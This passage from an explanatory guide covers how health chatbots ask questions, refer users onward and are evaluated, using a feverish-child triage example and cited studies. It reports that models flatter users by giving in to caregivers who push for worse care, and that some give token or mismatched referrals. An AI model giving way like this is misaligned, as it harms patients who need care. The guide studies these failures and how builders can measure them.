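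The ratio doesn't have to be exact. If a missed illness is given a weight of 50 instead of 100, asking is best between risks of 0.8% and 14.9%. If the weight is 200, asking is best between 0.2% and 4.1%. Both ranges include every risk from 0.8% to 4.1%, so people who disagree fourfold about how bad a missed illness is can still agree that asking is best for the person with a 1% risk.

They will disagree about some of the others, partly because the consequences fall on different people. A parent might accept 200 wasted trips to avoid one missed illness, but a crowded emergency department has to handle all 200. No calculation can settle whose ratio to use, but if the builder writes down the chosen ratio, the parent and the hospital can see it and argue about it.

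## Asking for what the user can tell, measure or show

A question only helps if the user can answer it. "Any other symptoms?" gives a parent no idea what to look for, and a parent asked "Is she lethargic?" may understand the word differently than a doctor would.

The assistant should first rule out an emergency, then ask the question whose answer is most likely to change its advice. It should use words the user understands, briefly explain why it is asking, and keep asking questions this way until no likely answer would change the advice. Triage nurses in emergency departments work in much the same way. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) notes that they have too little time for a full medical history, so they concentrate on information that could change their judgment of how urgently the patient needs care.

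### The first three questions about the feverish child

For the two-year-old with a fever, the assistant could begin: "If she's struggling to breathe, is having a fit, has blue, grey or blotchy skin, or has a rash that stays visible under a glass, call 999 now. If not, please try to wake her and tell me what happens. Sleepiness is common with a fever, but a child who is hard to wake needs emergency help." The warning comes first because the parent may not reply.

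| Question | Parent's reply | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What happens when you try to wake her? | "She barely opens her eyes" | Tells the parent to call 999 and asks nothing more |
| | "She's cross, but she's awake" | Asks question 2 |
| | "I'm at work" | Tells the parent to ring whoever is with her and have them try now |
| 2. Lift her top and watch her breathe. Does the skin suck in under her ribs? | "Yes" | Tells the parent to call 999 |
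| | "No" | Asks question 3 |
| | "I can't tell" | Tells the parent to phone a nurse line now |
| 3. When did she last have a wet nappy? | "Not since last night" | Tells the parent to have her seen today |
| | "An hour ago" | Asks about the remaining signs |

The emergency signs come from the NHS's *High temperature (fever) in children*, which is advice for parents. NICE's fever guideline gives less cautious advice to clinicians who assess a child by phone. If the child has a high-risk sign but her life doesn't seem to be in immediate danger, they should have her seen in person within two hours. Neither a parent nor a text-only assistant can easily judge whether the danger is immediate, so the assistant should follow the advice for parents.

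NICE also treats a reported sign differently from an observed one. Pallor puts a child in the high-risk group if a clinician sees it, but only in the intermediate group if a parent reports it.

Even if all three replies are reassuring, the assistant should ask whether the child's colour is normal and whether she is responding to people as usual, because NICE requires both, among other things, to count a child as low-risk. It should also ask about any rash, existing illness or regular medicine. It still doesn't need to ask for the exact temperature.

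Parents' descriptions are a good source of wording for the assistant's questions. In *Childhood fever*, one parent wasn't worried as long as the child was still playing, but called the doctor when he refused to eat or drink and just lay on the couch. "Is she playing at all?" is therefore a better question than "Is she lethargic?" Doctors interviewed for *Signs and symptoms in children with a serious infection* judged drowsiness partly by how little a child resisted. One was alarmed that a two-year-old with pneumonia let herself be examined so easily. The assistant could therefore ask whether the child objects to having her nappy changed.

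Parents seem to notice the signs that matter most. *Understanding parents’ decisions to seek care for children with serious bacterial infections* reports that parents were particularly alarmed by changes in consciousness, skin colour and breathing, which are similar to NICE's high-risk signs. But all the children had ended up in hospital, which may have shaped what their parents remembered.

### Advice that comes before the question

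Chatbots often give advice before they know enough. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that begin with a vague message and become more worrying, and tried each on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When they added a short instruction to ask first, none of the first replies gave self-care advice.

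However, the models didn't always ask the right questions. In one test case, a patient who is vomiting suspects food poisoning, but has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, so the vomiting could signal a life-threatening complication. In one version of the test, a simulated patient disclosed medical facts only when asked. The diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it, until a scripted message mentioned it.

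In the published summary, the instruction lists age, location, severity, timing and danger signs as things to ask about, but not existing illnesses or medicines. That may be why the models missed the diabetes. The counts are only a rough guide because there were so few conversations, but an assistant can easily ask anyone with a new symptom whether they have a long-term illness or take regular medicine. Users may not mention these unprompted, because someone who thinks they ate bad chicken has no reason to bring up their insulin.

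The models were more careful when the first message sounded alarming. All three responded to "chest hurt" with emergency warnings and questions. An assistant may therefore need the instruction most when a message sounds harmless. For vague symptoms, *CARE-Bench* (2026) also favours targeted questions with brief safety precautions over a long reply that mixes self-care, warnings and questions.

### When asking made diagnosis worse

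Simply telling a model to ask questions can make its answers less accurate. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam questions into conversations with a simulated patient. The model started with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and eventually had to choose from a list of answers. GPT and Llama models prompted to either ask or answer at each turn were on average 11.3% less accurate, in relative terms, than when they answered immediately from the same starting information. GPT-3.5's accuracy, for example, fell from 45.6% to 42.2%.

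In most cases the models asked nothing. When they did ask, they often repeated themselves or asked for facts that weren't in the patient's record, and these exchanges seem to have interfered with their answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to about 48% when the researchers removed repeated questions and rewrote the conversation as a paragraph, so some of its questions were useful.

Li and colleagues got better results by making the decision to ask depend on confidence. Before each turn, the model rated its confidence three times on a five-point scale, explaining each rating. If the average was too low, it asked another question. This method was 22.3% more accurate, again in relative terms, than letting the model choose between asking and answering. It closed about half of the accuracy gap between answering at once and answering with all the facts.

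The explanations also improved the questions, probably because they named what was missing. In one example, the model noted that the patient hadn't mentioned any history of liver disease, then asked about yellow skin, abdominal pain and dark urine.

These models are now very old. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a newer system that lists possible diagnoses and asks questions to tell them apart. Its largest gain in diagnostic accuracy was about 27 percentage points.

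### Testing the questions separately from the answer

A model can do well in MediQ without being good at asking questions, because final accuracy includes many correct guesses. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave a newer model, Qwen3-30B, only the opening information and made it choose an answer. It was right in 58–69% of cases, depending on the set of questions, compared with 86–91% when it had all the information. In the original MediQ study, GPT-3.5 got 36.7% right with no information about the patient.

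Huang and colleagues designed a test called MT-InfoSeek to avoid this problem. Each structured problem has rules, some known facts and a hidden answer, and the rules determine which missing facts would settle it. Suppose the model knows only that an animal can swim and is a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle. Learning that the animal has gills would identify it as a shark, but telling all four apart requires knowing whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers.

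The researchers run the same problem with each possible answer, so a model that always guesses "dolphin" fails when the answer is one of the other three animals. They also check whether the facts a model gathered were enough to determine the answer, regardless of what it answered.

The test has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are no longer the newest. In the logic problems, they almost always noticed that something was missing but underestimated how much. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. No model chose exactly the right two facts in more than 40% of these problems, and telling the models how many facts they needed helped only a little. They could solve the problems once they had the missing facts, so their difficulty was in asking for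 the right ones.

A poor first question did little harm if the model kept asking. The researchers compared logic conversations in which the first question was useful with ones in which only the second was. For 12 of 14 models, the share of conversations that ended with enough information differed by no more than five percentage points between the two groups.

In the logic and biology problems, models also often gathered more of the necessary facts by spreading their questions over several turns than by asking the same number at once. This suggests that an assistant should ask a few questions at a time and check after each reply what is still missing.

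The order of the questions mattered in the medical problems, which came from clinical guidelines and textbooks. For example, whether pelvic pain is new or long-standing determines which examination should come next. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate, even when they eventually got every fact they needed.

The test treats all questions as equally burdensome, and each problem has a set of facts that is enough to solve it. Real users may misunderstand a question or not know the answer, so a model that does well on the test may still struggle when questioning a worried parent.

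### Which questions users answer

People seem happy to answer a chatbot's questions if they notice them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four Google studies in which 163 people asked about their own health. In the first study, participants compared a chatbot that answered immediately with one that first asked questions for several turns, and 8 of 10 preferred the one that asked questions. One participant said using it was more like talking to a doctor.

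In the second study, some replies were long, and the questions could appear in the middle or at the end. Only one of ten participants answered the questions directly. Others changed the subject or asked for more detail, and one thought the questions were rhetorical. Participants still said they liked the longer answers, so making every reply short wouldn't please everyone.

For the third study, the researchers tried separating the questions from the answer. Six participants preferred the questions in the left column and the answer in the right, while four preferred everything in one column. The researchers also tried hiding the answer behind a button, but some participants didn't realise they could open it.

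In the fourth study, 130 people used both a two-column chatbot that asked questions and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found the two-column chatbot more helpful and better tailored to them, and their conversations with it about symptoms were longer, averaging 4.96 turns compared with 3.29. But they had no clear preference for which to use next time. The study can't separate the effect of the layout from that of the questions. It also measured satisfaction, not whether the advice was right, so the Fitbit study is better evidence that questions improve accuracy.

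*Towards better health conversations* (Schaekermann and Sayres, 2025) reports that people engaged less when questions were irrelevant, badly worded or buried in long paragraphs. Google's chatbot asks at most three questions at a time and gives its best answer so far. It also explains how the user's last reply changed that answer, which gives the user a reason to keep replying.

When someone asks about diet or exercise, it is sensible for the assistant to give a provisional answer along with its questions. This is riskier when the user is vomiting, because they might read the advice about food poisoning and leave without answering. If a missing fact could mean that the user needs emergency care rather than care at home, the assistant should give only the warning signs until the user has answered.

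### Measurements at home

A child's age determines whether taking their temperature is worthwhile. A reading of 38°C or more puts a baby under three months in NICE's high-risk group, so it can determine what to do next. For babies aged three to six months, 39°C or more means at least intermediate risk.

Parents who haven't used a thermometer are better at ruling out a fever than at detecting one. *Accuracy of parents’ subjective assessment of paediatric fever with thermometer measured fever* reports that thermometer readings at a GP surgery very often matched parents' belief that their child had no fever, but less often matched their belief that the child had one. NICE still tells clinicians to take a parent's report of fever seriously, and a fever can come and go.

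When a parent reports a child's temperature, the assistant should ask how they took it. The NHS recommends holding a digital thermometer in the child's armpit with the arm closed over it, and waiting a few minutes first if the child has just had a bath or been under a blanket. NICE considers forehead chemical thermometers unreliable.

Parents can also count breaths. In a feverish child over a year old, more than 40 breaths a minute is a warning sign and more than 60 a high-risk one. The assistant could ask, "While she's calm, can you watch her tummy and count how many times it rises in a full minute?" Counting for only 15 seconds and multiplying by four would turn one miscounted breath into an error of four. Toddlers wriggle, so the assistant should treat 39 and 41 as almost the same result. If the child is visibly struggling to breathe, the parent should call for help instead of counting.

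A home blood pressure monitor can reveal a problem the user can't feel, but a single reading taken after climbing the stairs means little. When doctors in England use home readings to diagnose high blood pressure, they typically ask for two readings every morning and two every evening for at least four days. They discard the first day's readings and average the rest. The assistant can explain this and compare the average with the home threshold of 135/85, which is lower than the clinic threshold of 140/90. If the user also has chest pain or sudden weakness on one side, they need emergency help immediately.

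NICE warns that some pulse oximeters overestimate oxygen levels, including in people with dark skin, so a normal reading shouldn't outweigh obvious difficulty breathing.

### Photographs, voice and linked records

An ordinary photograph can show the shape and colour of a rash, but not whether it fades under pressure. The parent should check by pressing a clear glass against the rash. If it doesn't fade, they should call 999 instead of uploading a picture. Poor light can hide a change of colour, and such changes are often harder to see on brown or black skin, as with the baby whose heart defect the clinician missed.

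Sayres and colleagues cite studies in which apps that analyse photographs of skin helped people understand and sometimes name their condition. But people tended to fixate on the example images the apps showed them. Use of a skin cancer detection app was also associated with more healthcare claims for skin cancers, which could mean better detection, overdiagnosis or both. None of this establishes that people went on to choose the right care.

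A photograph of a contract shows the assistant the actual wording rather than the user's summary. The woman who was offered £40,000 to leave her job should photograph every page, because the clause about joining a competitor may be on a page she thought unimportant. She can cover names and account numbers first. The assistant should quote the clause it relies on so she can check that it read the photograph correctly.

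Voice input can convey some of what typing leaves out, such as breathlessness or a long pause, but only if the model receives the sound. If the product first converts speech to text, the assistant receives only the words, which may contain transcription errors. It should repeat doses and dates back to the user, since "fifteen" and "fifty" are easy to confuse.

A smartwatch can show how someone's heart rate compares with their usual rate, which a doctor may not know. But a pulse of 130 could be due to an illness or a run, so the assistant still needs to ask what the person was doing.

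A linked medical record would probably have shown the assistant that the vomiting patient used insulin, but not that they had skipped a dose, because records list prescriptions and don't show whether the patient took them. The record would still have let the assistant ask a much better question: "You take insulin. Have you missed any doses?"

More information can also make a model less likely to ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous request when prompted to check, but often answer it anyway, and that giving them retrieved documents makes this worse. An ambiguous request differs from a missing fact, but models in ClinTraceBench also acknowledged fewer gaps when they had the full history. A builder can test the same cases with and without the linked record, and count how often the record improves the advice and how often it leads the assistant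 to skip a necessary question.

### How asking goes wrong

| Failure | Example | Sign in the conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire | Twelve questions in one message | Users answer the first two or change the subject |
| Leading question | "She's drinking normally, isn't she?" | Nearly everyone agrees |
| Asking for what the user can't know | "Is her chest clear?" | Users guess or reply "I think so" |
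| Ignoring the reply | Recommending rest after "I can't wake her" | The advice is the same whatever users say |

A two-part question can also get a misleading answer. If the assistant asks "Is she drinking and having wet nappies?", the parent may say yes when only the first part is true.

Models can fail to use replies even when they can identify the important information in them. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* tested how accurately six models rated the urgency of simulated triage cases when different parts of the conversation were removed. Removing the opening exchange about the patient's main complaint changed the models' accuracy, but removing later exchanges hardly affected it. Two of the models could identify danger signs in those later exchanges. Yet the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect gave the correct rating a lower probability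 as the conversation went on. Turning on the models' reasoning mostly didn't help.

Zhu and colleagues likewise found that the models best at obtaining facts weren't always the best at using them, so a builder should test the two skills separately. To test whether the assistant uses what it's told, the builder can change one of the user's replies and run the conversation again. If the assistant gives the same advice after "she woke up and asked for juice" as after "she barely opened her eyes", it isn't using the answer.

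## Deferring to someone who can find out

Suppose the feverish child wakes up cross and breathes comfortably, but hasn't had a wet nappy since last night. More questions won't help much, because somebody has to examine her to judge how dehydrated she is. The assistant could write "please consult a doctor", but the parent may have opened the chat to decide whether to do that. *CARE-Bench* cites a KFF finding that 41% of people who use AI for health information do so largely to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

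### What a useful deferral contains

The assistant could write this instead:

> It's good that she woke up properly and is breathing comfortably. But no wet nappy since last night can mean she's dehydrated. I can't tell how badly, or what is causing the fever, so a doctor or nurse should examine her today.
>
> Ring your GP surgery now. If they can't see her today, call 111. Until she's seen, offer small drinks often, and if she naps, check that she wakes easily.
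>
> Call 999 if she becomes hard to wake, struggles to breathe, has a fit, turns blue, grey or blotchy, or gets a rash that stays visible under a glass. If she refuses all drinks or keeps vomiting, call 111 straight away instead of waiting for the appointment.
>
> You can read this out when you ring: "She's two and has had a fever for two days. I haven't taken her temperature. She's sleepy but wakes fully, and her breathing looks normal. She hasn't had a wet nappy since last night. I haven't checked her vaccinations."

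Telling a parent to "consult a doctor" leaves them to work out which doctor, how soon and what for. One parent would book the first free appointment, on Thursday, and another would drive straight to the emergency department. Neither would know what to do in the meantime or what should make them change the plan.

Telling the parent what the assistant couldn't establish also helps them when they contact the doctor's surgery. If the receptionist offers a phone appointment, the parent can explain that the child needs to be examined in person. Otherwise the assistant may have deferred to someone who can't see the child either.

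The note for the surgery also lists what nobody has checked. If it left out "temperature not taken", a nurse might assume that the parent had taken the temperature and found nothing alarming.

Preparing people for a clinician visit makes them feel more ready for it. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, 802 US adults used either a minimally instructed chatbot or one that asked about their situation, told them what to expect and suggested questions for the clinician. Among those who answered a survey afterwards, 74% of people who used the second chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57% of those who used the first. Both chatbots wrote a summary, so that doesn't explain the difference. Two weeks later, only 59 people reported that they had seen a clinician, which is too few to show whether the preparation changed the visits. About 70% of them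 in each group had raised the topics they prepared.

The clinician may not read the summary. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Boston clinic where Google's AI system AMIE interviewed 100 patients by text before their urgent care appointments. The clinic sent each clinician a transcript and summary, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to look at either. The parent should therefore say "no wet nappy since last night" to the clinician, even if the surgery already has the note.

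### What GPs say, write down and send

The warning signs in the message are safety-netting, which doctors have long used when they aren't sure of a diagnosis. A Welsh GP quoted in *Clinical risk in remote consultations in general practice* (Rosen, Wieringa and colleagues, 2022) describes doing this for back pain. If the patient's story sounds ordinary, the GP says the pain should improve in a couple of weeks, then lists warning signs such as numb legs or a weak bladder. The GP usually follows up with a text message and a leaflet, and records the advice.

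Most calls are less thorough. Edwards and colleagues listened to 96 recorded GP phone calls in south-west England and heard safety-netting in 58 of them, about the same share as in an earlier study of face-to-face visits. Nearly all the other calls ended with a planned follow-up. But patients got written advice after only four of the calls, and in about two-thirds of the spoken warnings, GPs didn't say how soon to act. GPs gave safety-netting for 51% of the problems they dealt with first in a call and for 22% of those they dealt with third or later.

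An assistant can easily do better on some of this because its advice is already in writing. If a parent asks about a fever, a rash and a sore ear, the assistant can give warning signs for all three. It should list them separately from the rest of the explanation, so the parent can find them again quickly during the night.

Patients often misremember whether they received this advice. Of 55 patients who had received it and answered a questionnaire, 38 remembered getting it. Of 35 patients who hadn't received any, 13 also remembered getting it, though some may have been thinking of a planned follow-up. The likelihood ratio is (38 ÷ 55) ÷ (13 ÷ 35), or about 1.9, so a patient's memory of getting the advice is only weak evidence that they did. If a user writes "the doctor told me what to watch for", the assistant should ask what the doctor said.

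People are more likely to follow safety-netting advice if they understand the reason for it, what to do and who is responsible for doing it, according to *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up* (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022). With a chat assistant, the user is usually responsible for all of the follow-up, and the assistant should say so: "I can't check on her later, so please set an alarm and look at her yourself."

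*Tailoring communication practices to support effective delivery of telehealth in general practice* describes how GPs and patients repeat information back to each other to confirm they have understood it. An assistant could check a user's understanding by asking, "What would make you call 999 tonight?"

It is much less clear whether safety-netting prevents harm. Payne and colleagues linked its absence to serious harm in remote care, but nobody knows how often GPs leave it out without consequences. Edwards and colleagues didn't assess whether the advice was clinically appropriate, and they call for research on whether it improves outcomes. Safety-netting takes an assistant only a few lines of text, so it is worth including even if the benefit is small.

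### Disclaimers and advice to see a professional

A referral tells the user what to do, unlike a disclaimer such as "I'm an AI, not a doctor", which describes the assistant. Studies that count disclaimers can produce very different results from studies that count referrals.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell every year, from 26.3% for the only 2022 model tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to 0.97% for the 2025 models. The researchers didn't count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer, so the decline doesn't mean that models stopped referring people to doctors.

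Models very often referred users to professionals in 2025. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 227 real patient questions, and 97% of the 908 replies indicated that the user should consult a professional. All four models referred people more firmly when the case was more urgent, which is reassuring. But a doctor and a psychologist had judged online advice a sufficient first step for 77 of the questions. Three of the models told the user outright to see a professional in 88–89% of their replies. Even if all their replies without such a referral were to those 77 questions, each of the three models must have sent more than 60% of these users to a professional.

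Results from 2026 are similar, at least for mental health. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 replies from 41 models to descriptions of 19 cases. They found advice to consult a professional in 85% of replies and a disclaimer in 11%. The 11% doesn't necessarily mean that disclaimers are coming back, because the questions were different and a few models produced many of the disclaimers. Twenty-one models included one in fewer than 2% of replies, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%.

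The models gave a referral in 95% of replies to patients and caregivers and in 66% of replies to clinicians. Referring clinicians less often makes sense, but their messages were also in medical shorthand, while the others were in everyday language. The study can't show whether the models responded to who was asking or to how they wrote. A nurse who describes her own symptoms in shorthand might get fewer referrals than she should.

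Users learn little about their own case from "see a professional" when nearly every reply contains it. Telling them how soon to go is more informative because that varies with urgency.

### Whether users act on the advice

A disclaimer doesn't reliably make people more careful. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies, including three about a child with a high fever. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. This is weak evidence, because the replies also differed in other ways and people only said what they would do. But 20 of the 115 participants thought the wrong advice about the feverish child was accurate, and they couldn't have learned what was wrong with it from a general warning about AI.

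What a chatbot advises can affect the care patients receive. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital, in which patients could use a chatbot before seeing the doctor. Their care changed in the direction the chatbot advised. These patients were already at the hospital, though, so the trial can't show how many people would go there because a chatbot told them to.

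### When the user can't or won't go

A pharmacist, a free nurse line or a community clinic may be able to establish the missing fact if the user can't afford a doctor. Most US emergency departments must by law assess anyone who comes in, even if they can't pay, though they can still send a bill. The assistant should mention both the right to be assessed and the possible bill, because fear of the bill may be why the user is asking a chatbot. Some people can't use a phone service. Rosen and colleagues heard about homeless patients who had no mobile and couldn't wait at a hostel for a call back, but could still knock on the surgery door.

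Some users could see a doctor but refuse to go. The assistant should ask why, because the reason may be easy to address. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) reports that people in urban India often saw advice to rest as doing nothing, and one asked why anyone would miss work to hear it from a doctor. A parent who expects to hear "rest and fluids" again may agree to go after learning that the doctor will check for dehydration.

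Models tend to give in when a user keeps pushing. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, wrote 450 cases about children, older people and animals, and had a simulated caregiver ask for worse care than the patient needed. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in its first reply in 7% of the cases where it had answered a neutral question appropriately. The figure rose to 42% after one more message from the caregiver and to 70% by the fifth reply. In conversations without such a request, it reached only 19%.

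Practical difficulties were the most effective argument. GPT-5.6 Sol gave inappropriate advice in 34% of cases when the caregiver simply preferred the worse option, and in 65% when the caregiver also stressed how hard it would be to manage the right care. A parent who says "I've no car and two other kids" is making the same argument and may well be telling the truth.

The assistant should take the difficulty seriously without changing its view of what the child needs. It could say: "I still think she should be seen today. If you really can't get there, ring 111 now and tell them you have no transport. Check her every hour tonight, and call 999 for any of the signs I listed." This gives the parent a fallback while making clear that having the child seen today would be better. In one of Mishra and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its objections but still offered unnecessary acid-reducing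 medicine for a baby who was spitting up.

A user may also be afraid of the authorities. For example, a parent might fear losing their children, or a migrant might fear deportation. The assistant shouldn't promise that nobody will be told, because it doesn't know that, and many professionals have to report some dangers. It can suggest ringing a helpline anonymously to ask what the helpline would report and to whom. It can also look up whether local clinics share information with immigration officials. If the child needs an ambulance, the assistant should say so first and address the fear afterwards.

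In a crisis, ending the conversation can do harm. Someone who has just told a chatbot that they want to die may take "I can't help with this, please call a helpline" as another rejection. The assistant can keep talking while the person contacts someone: "Can you text your sister now? I'll stay here while you do. What would you like to say to her?" The conversation could also replace talking to the sister, so the assistant should keep asking whether she has replied.

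If an abuser may be nearby, the assistant should ask whether it is safe to talk before it writes a summary or a list of phone numbers that the abuser could find. Clinicians told Rosen and colleagues about abusive partners who stayed out of sight while controlling what a patient said.

### Whether an imperfect answer is better than none

Some people will not see a doctor whatever the assistant says. If the assistant only refers them, they get nothing, whereas advice on home care and warning signs might help. But a useful answer may also persuade people who would have seen a doctor to stay at home. The better choice therefore depends on how many people are in each group.

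As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people ask about a symptom, and the 20 who are seriously ill are as likely as the rest to go to a doctor. If the assistant says only "see a doctor", 60% go, which leaves 8 ill people at home. If it also explains how to manage the symptom and which warning signs to watch for, only 50% go, which leaves 10 ill people at home. But if more than 2 of those 10 act on the warning signs in time, the fuller answer leaves fewer ill people without care.

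Nobody has measured either number well. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit because of AI advice, but some of them probably didn't need to go. The alternative to an AI answer is often a search engine, and in the Oxford trial people without a chatbot were better at naming relevant conditions than people with one. The case for giving an imperfect answer is therefore strongest for people who have no other good source of help.

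For the feverish child, the assistant can avoid most of this dilemma by first saying how soon she should be seen and then discussing drinks. A parent who reads only the first paragraph will still know that the child needs to be seen today.

### Clinicians who check the advice first

A product can also have a clinician review the assistant's work before the user gets any advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE built this way. The system interviews the patient by text but may not give a diagnosis or recommend treatment, and a second AI agent checks every reply for such advice. The system then writes a medical note and a draft message for the patient. A doctor can edit both, and either send the message or arrange to speak to the patient directly.

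The researchers tested the system with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, less experienced doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same restrictions. The reviewing doctors didn't know who had done each interview.

| Measure | AI system | Doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
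| Draft messages accepted, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Favourable rating of overall quality after review | 68% | 35% | 43% |

The comparison probably makes the clinicians look worse than they are, because they had to interview patients by text without saying what they thought, which they don't normally do. Reviewing the AI's work took a doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

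When doctors reviewed the AI's notes, their edits improved the diagnosis in only about 7% of scenarios and made it worse in 22%. Independent doctors rated the reviewer's final decision favourably in only half of the AI's cases, and mostly objected to how the reviewer had edited the notes. The AI had also covered only 64% of the danger signs it should have asked about. A reviewer reading a tidy note may not notice that the AI failed to ask a question, although the independent doctors thought information was lacking in only 7% of the AI's cases.

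A system like this also needs an exception for emergencies. A parent whose child is hard to wake can't wait for a doctor to approve a draft, but under the researchers' definition, telling that parent to take the child to hospital now would probably count as individual advice, which needs the doctor's approval.

In the Boston study, a doctor watched each of the 100 conversations live and could step in at any time. AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses to discuss at their appointment. The doctors never had to stop a conversation, but they spoke up in three. In one they checked for a possible emergency, in another they corrected a date, and in the third they explained when to seek emergency care. So in at least one conversation, a doctor thought the patient needed clearer advice about when to get help.

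AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Its treatment plans, which the patients didn't see, were about as appropriate and safe as the clinicians' plans but less practical and less cost-effective. Staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study had no comparison group. It therefore supports supervised use with fairly low-risk patients, but provides little evidence about unsupervised use, such as by a parent alone with a chatbot at night. Most services also can't afford to assign a doctor to each conversation.

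### How deferral goes wrong

Sometimes a referral mainly protects whoever gives it. In Edwards and colleagues' survey, 15 of the 28 clinicians said they gave safety-netting advice as much for legal reasons as for the patient. That motive does no harm if the advice is good. People building an assistant should worry when its referrals describe the assistant ("I'm not a medical professional") and stay the same whether a sick child is playing or limp.

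Another failure is to reassure the user and then add a token referral, such as telling a parent, "This is almost certainly a virus and she'll be fine in a few days. If you're concerned, consult a healthcare professional." The first sentence gives the parent a reason not to be concerned, so the second will rarely apply. The parent may also miss the referral entirely. In a study by Flathers and colleagues, pairs of people who read the same replies disagreed in 23% of cases about whether the reply advised seeing a professional.

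The urgency of an assistant's referral may also not match its own reasoning. It might write "possible dehydration, needs examination today" in its notes but tell the parent to "make an appointment if this continues". A builder can find such cases by comparing the notes with the reply, or by asking the model separately how soon the child should be seen. An assistant can also make the opposite error, finding every sign reassuring but still telling the parent to call 999.

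Some mismatches come from a missing condition rather than a mistake. Flathers and colleagues asked models to rate treatments as a first choice for each case, and 83 of the 621 treatments that the models commonly recommended had an average rating below zero. The models usually attached conditions to these 83, such as trying something else first. Similarly, "go to hospital" may be consistent with notes that call the child low-risk if the full sentence is "go to hospital if she becomes hard to wake".

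## Measuring whether an assistant asks and defers when it should

A test of whether an assistant refers people to a doctor when it should needs to count both missed serious illnesses and unnecessary visits. Otherwise a useless assistant can get full marks, either by sending everyone to a doctor when only missed illnesses count or by sending no one when only unnecessary visits do.

### Two policies compared

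In this invented example, 1,000 people describe a symptom and 20 of them are seriously ill. Each visit to a doctor carries a penalty of 2, and each missed illness a penalty of 100. Under policy A, the assistant refers 300 people to a doctor and misses 2 of the 20 who are ill. Under policy B, it refers 100 and misses 5.

Cost of A = 300 × 2 + 2 × 100 = 800

Cost of B = 100 × 2 + 5 × 100 = 700

B is better at this penalty. If the penalty for a missed illness is 200, A is better, with a total penalty of 1,000 against 1,200 for B. The policies tie when the penalty for a miss is about 133.

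In the next table, *under-triage* means advising less urgent care than the case needs, and *over-triage* means advising more urgent care than it needs.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Always defer | Never defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share answered | 70% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Accuracy among those answered | 99.7% | 99.4% | Undefined | 98% |
| Wrong answers over all cases | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0% | 2% |
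| Under-triage, among the seriously ill | 10% | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Over-triage, among everyone else | 28.8% | 8.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Total cost if a miss costs 100 | 800 | 700 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

Accuracy among those answered hardly separates policies A and B. Under-triage shows the difference much better.

### How to cheat on each measure

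| Measure | An easy way to score well |
|---|---|
| Share answered | Answer everything |
| Accuracy among those answered | Answer only the easiest cases |
| Wrong answers over all cases | Always defer, or add easy cases to the test |
| Wrong answers before the evidence was complete | Keep asking, or guess and be lucky |
| Under-triage | Always defer, or define it loosely |
| Over-triage | Never defer |
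| Curve of error against share answered | Rank the cases well, then answer all of them anyway |
| Total weighted cost | Choose the price or the mix of cases afterwards |

It is hard to spot when the builder has added easy cases. If the builder adds 1,000 people with obviously harmless complaints and policy B answers them all correctly, its wrong answers fall from 0.5% to 0.25% of cases, even though B still misses a quarter of the seriously ill.

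A loose definition of an unsafe answer can hide even more errors. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, found that Llama 3.1 8B sent none of 100 emergency patients home, so it looked completely safe on a measure that counted only that error. But the model told 77 of them to be seen that day instead of immediately, a delay that could kill someone with meningitis.

A test can count wrong answers given before the evidence was complete only if it hides some facts at first. Yang and Wu divide the number of these errors by the number of cases with hidden facts. Their measure doesn't penalize a lucky guess, although the same guess could be wrong for the next patient.

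To draw the curve of error against share answered, the tester ranks the cases from safest to riskiest by the assistant's own estimate, then calculates what the error rate would be if the assistant answered only the safest 10%, the safest 20%, and so on. A good curve stays low until most cases are answered. It shows that the assistant can tell easy cases from hard ones, but not where it stops answering.

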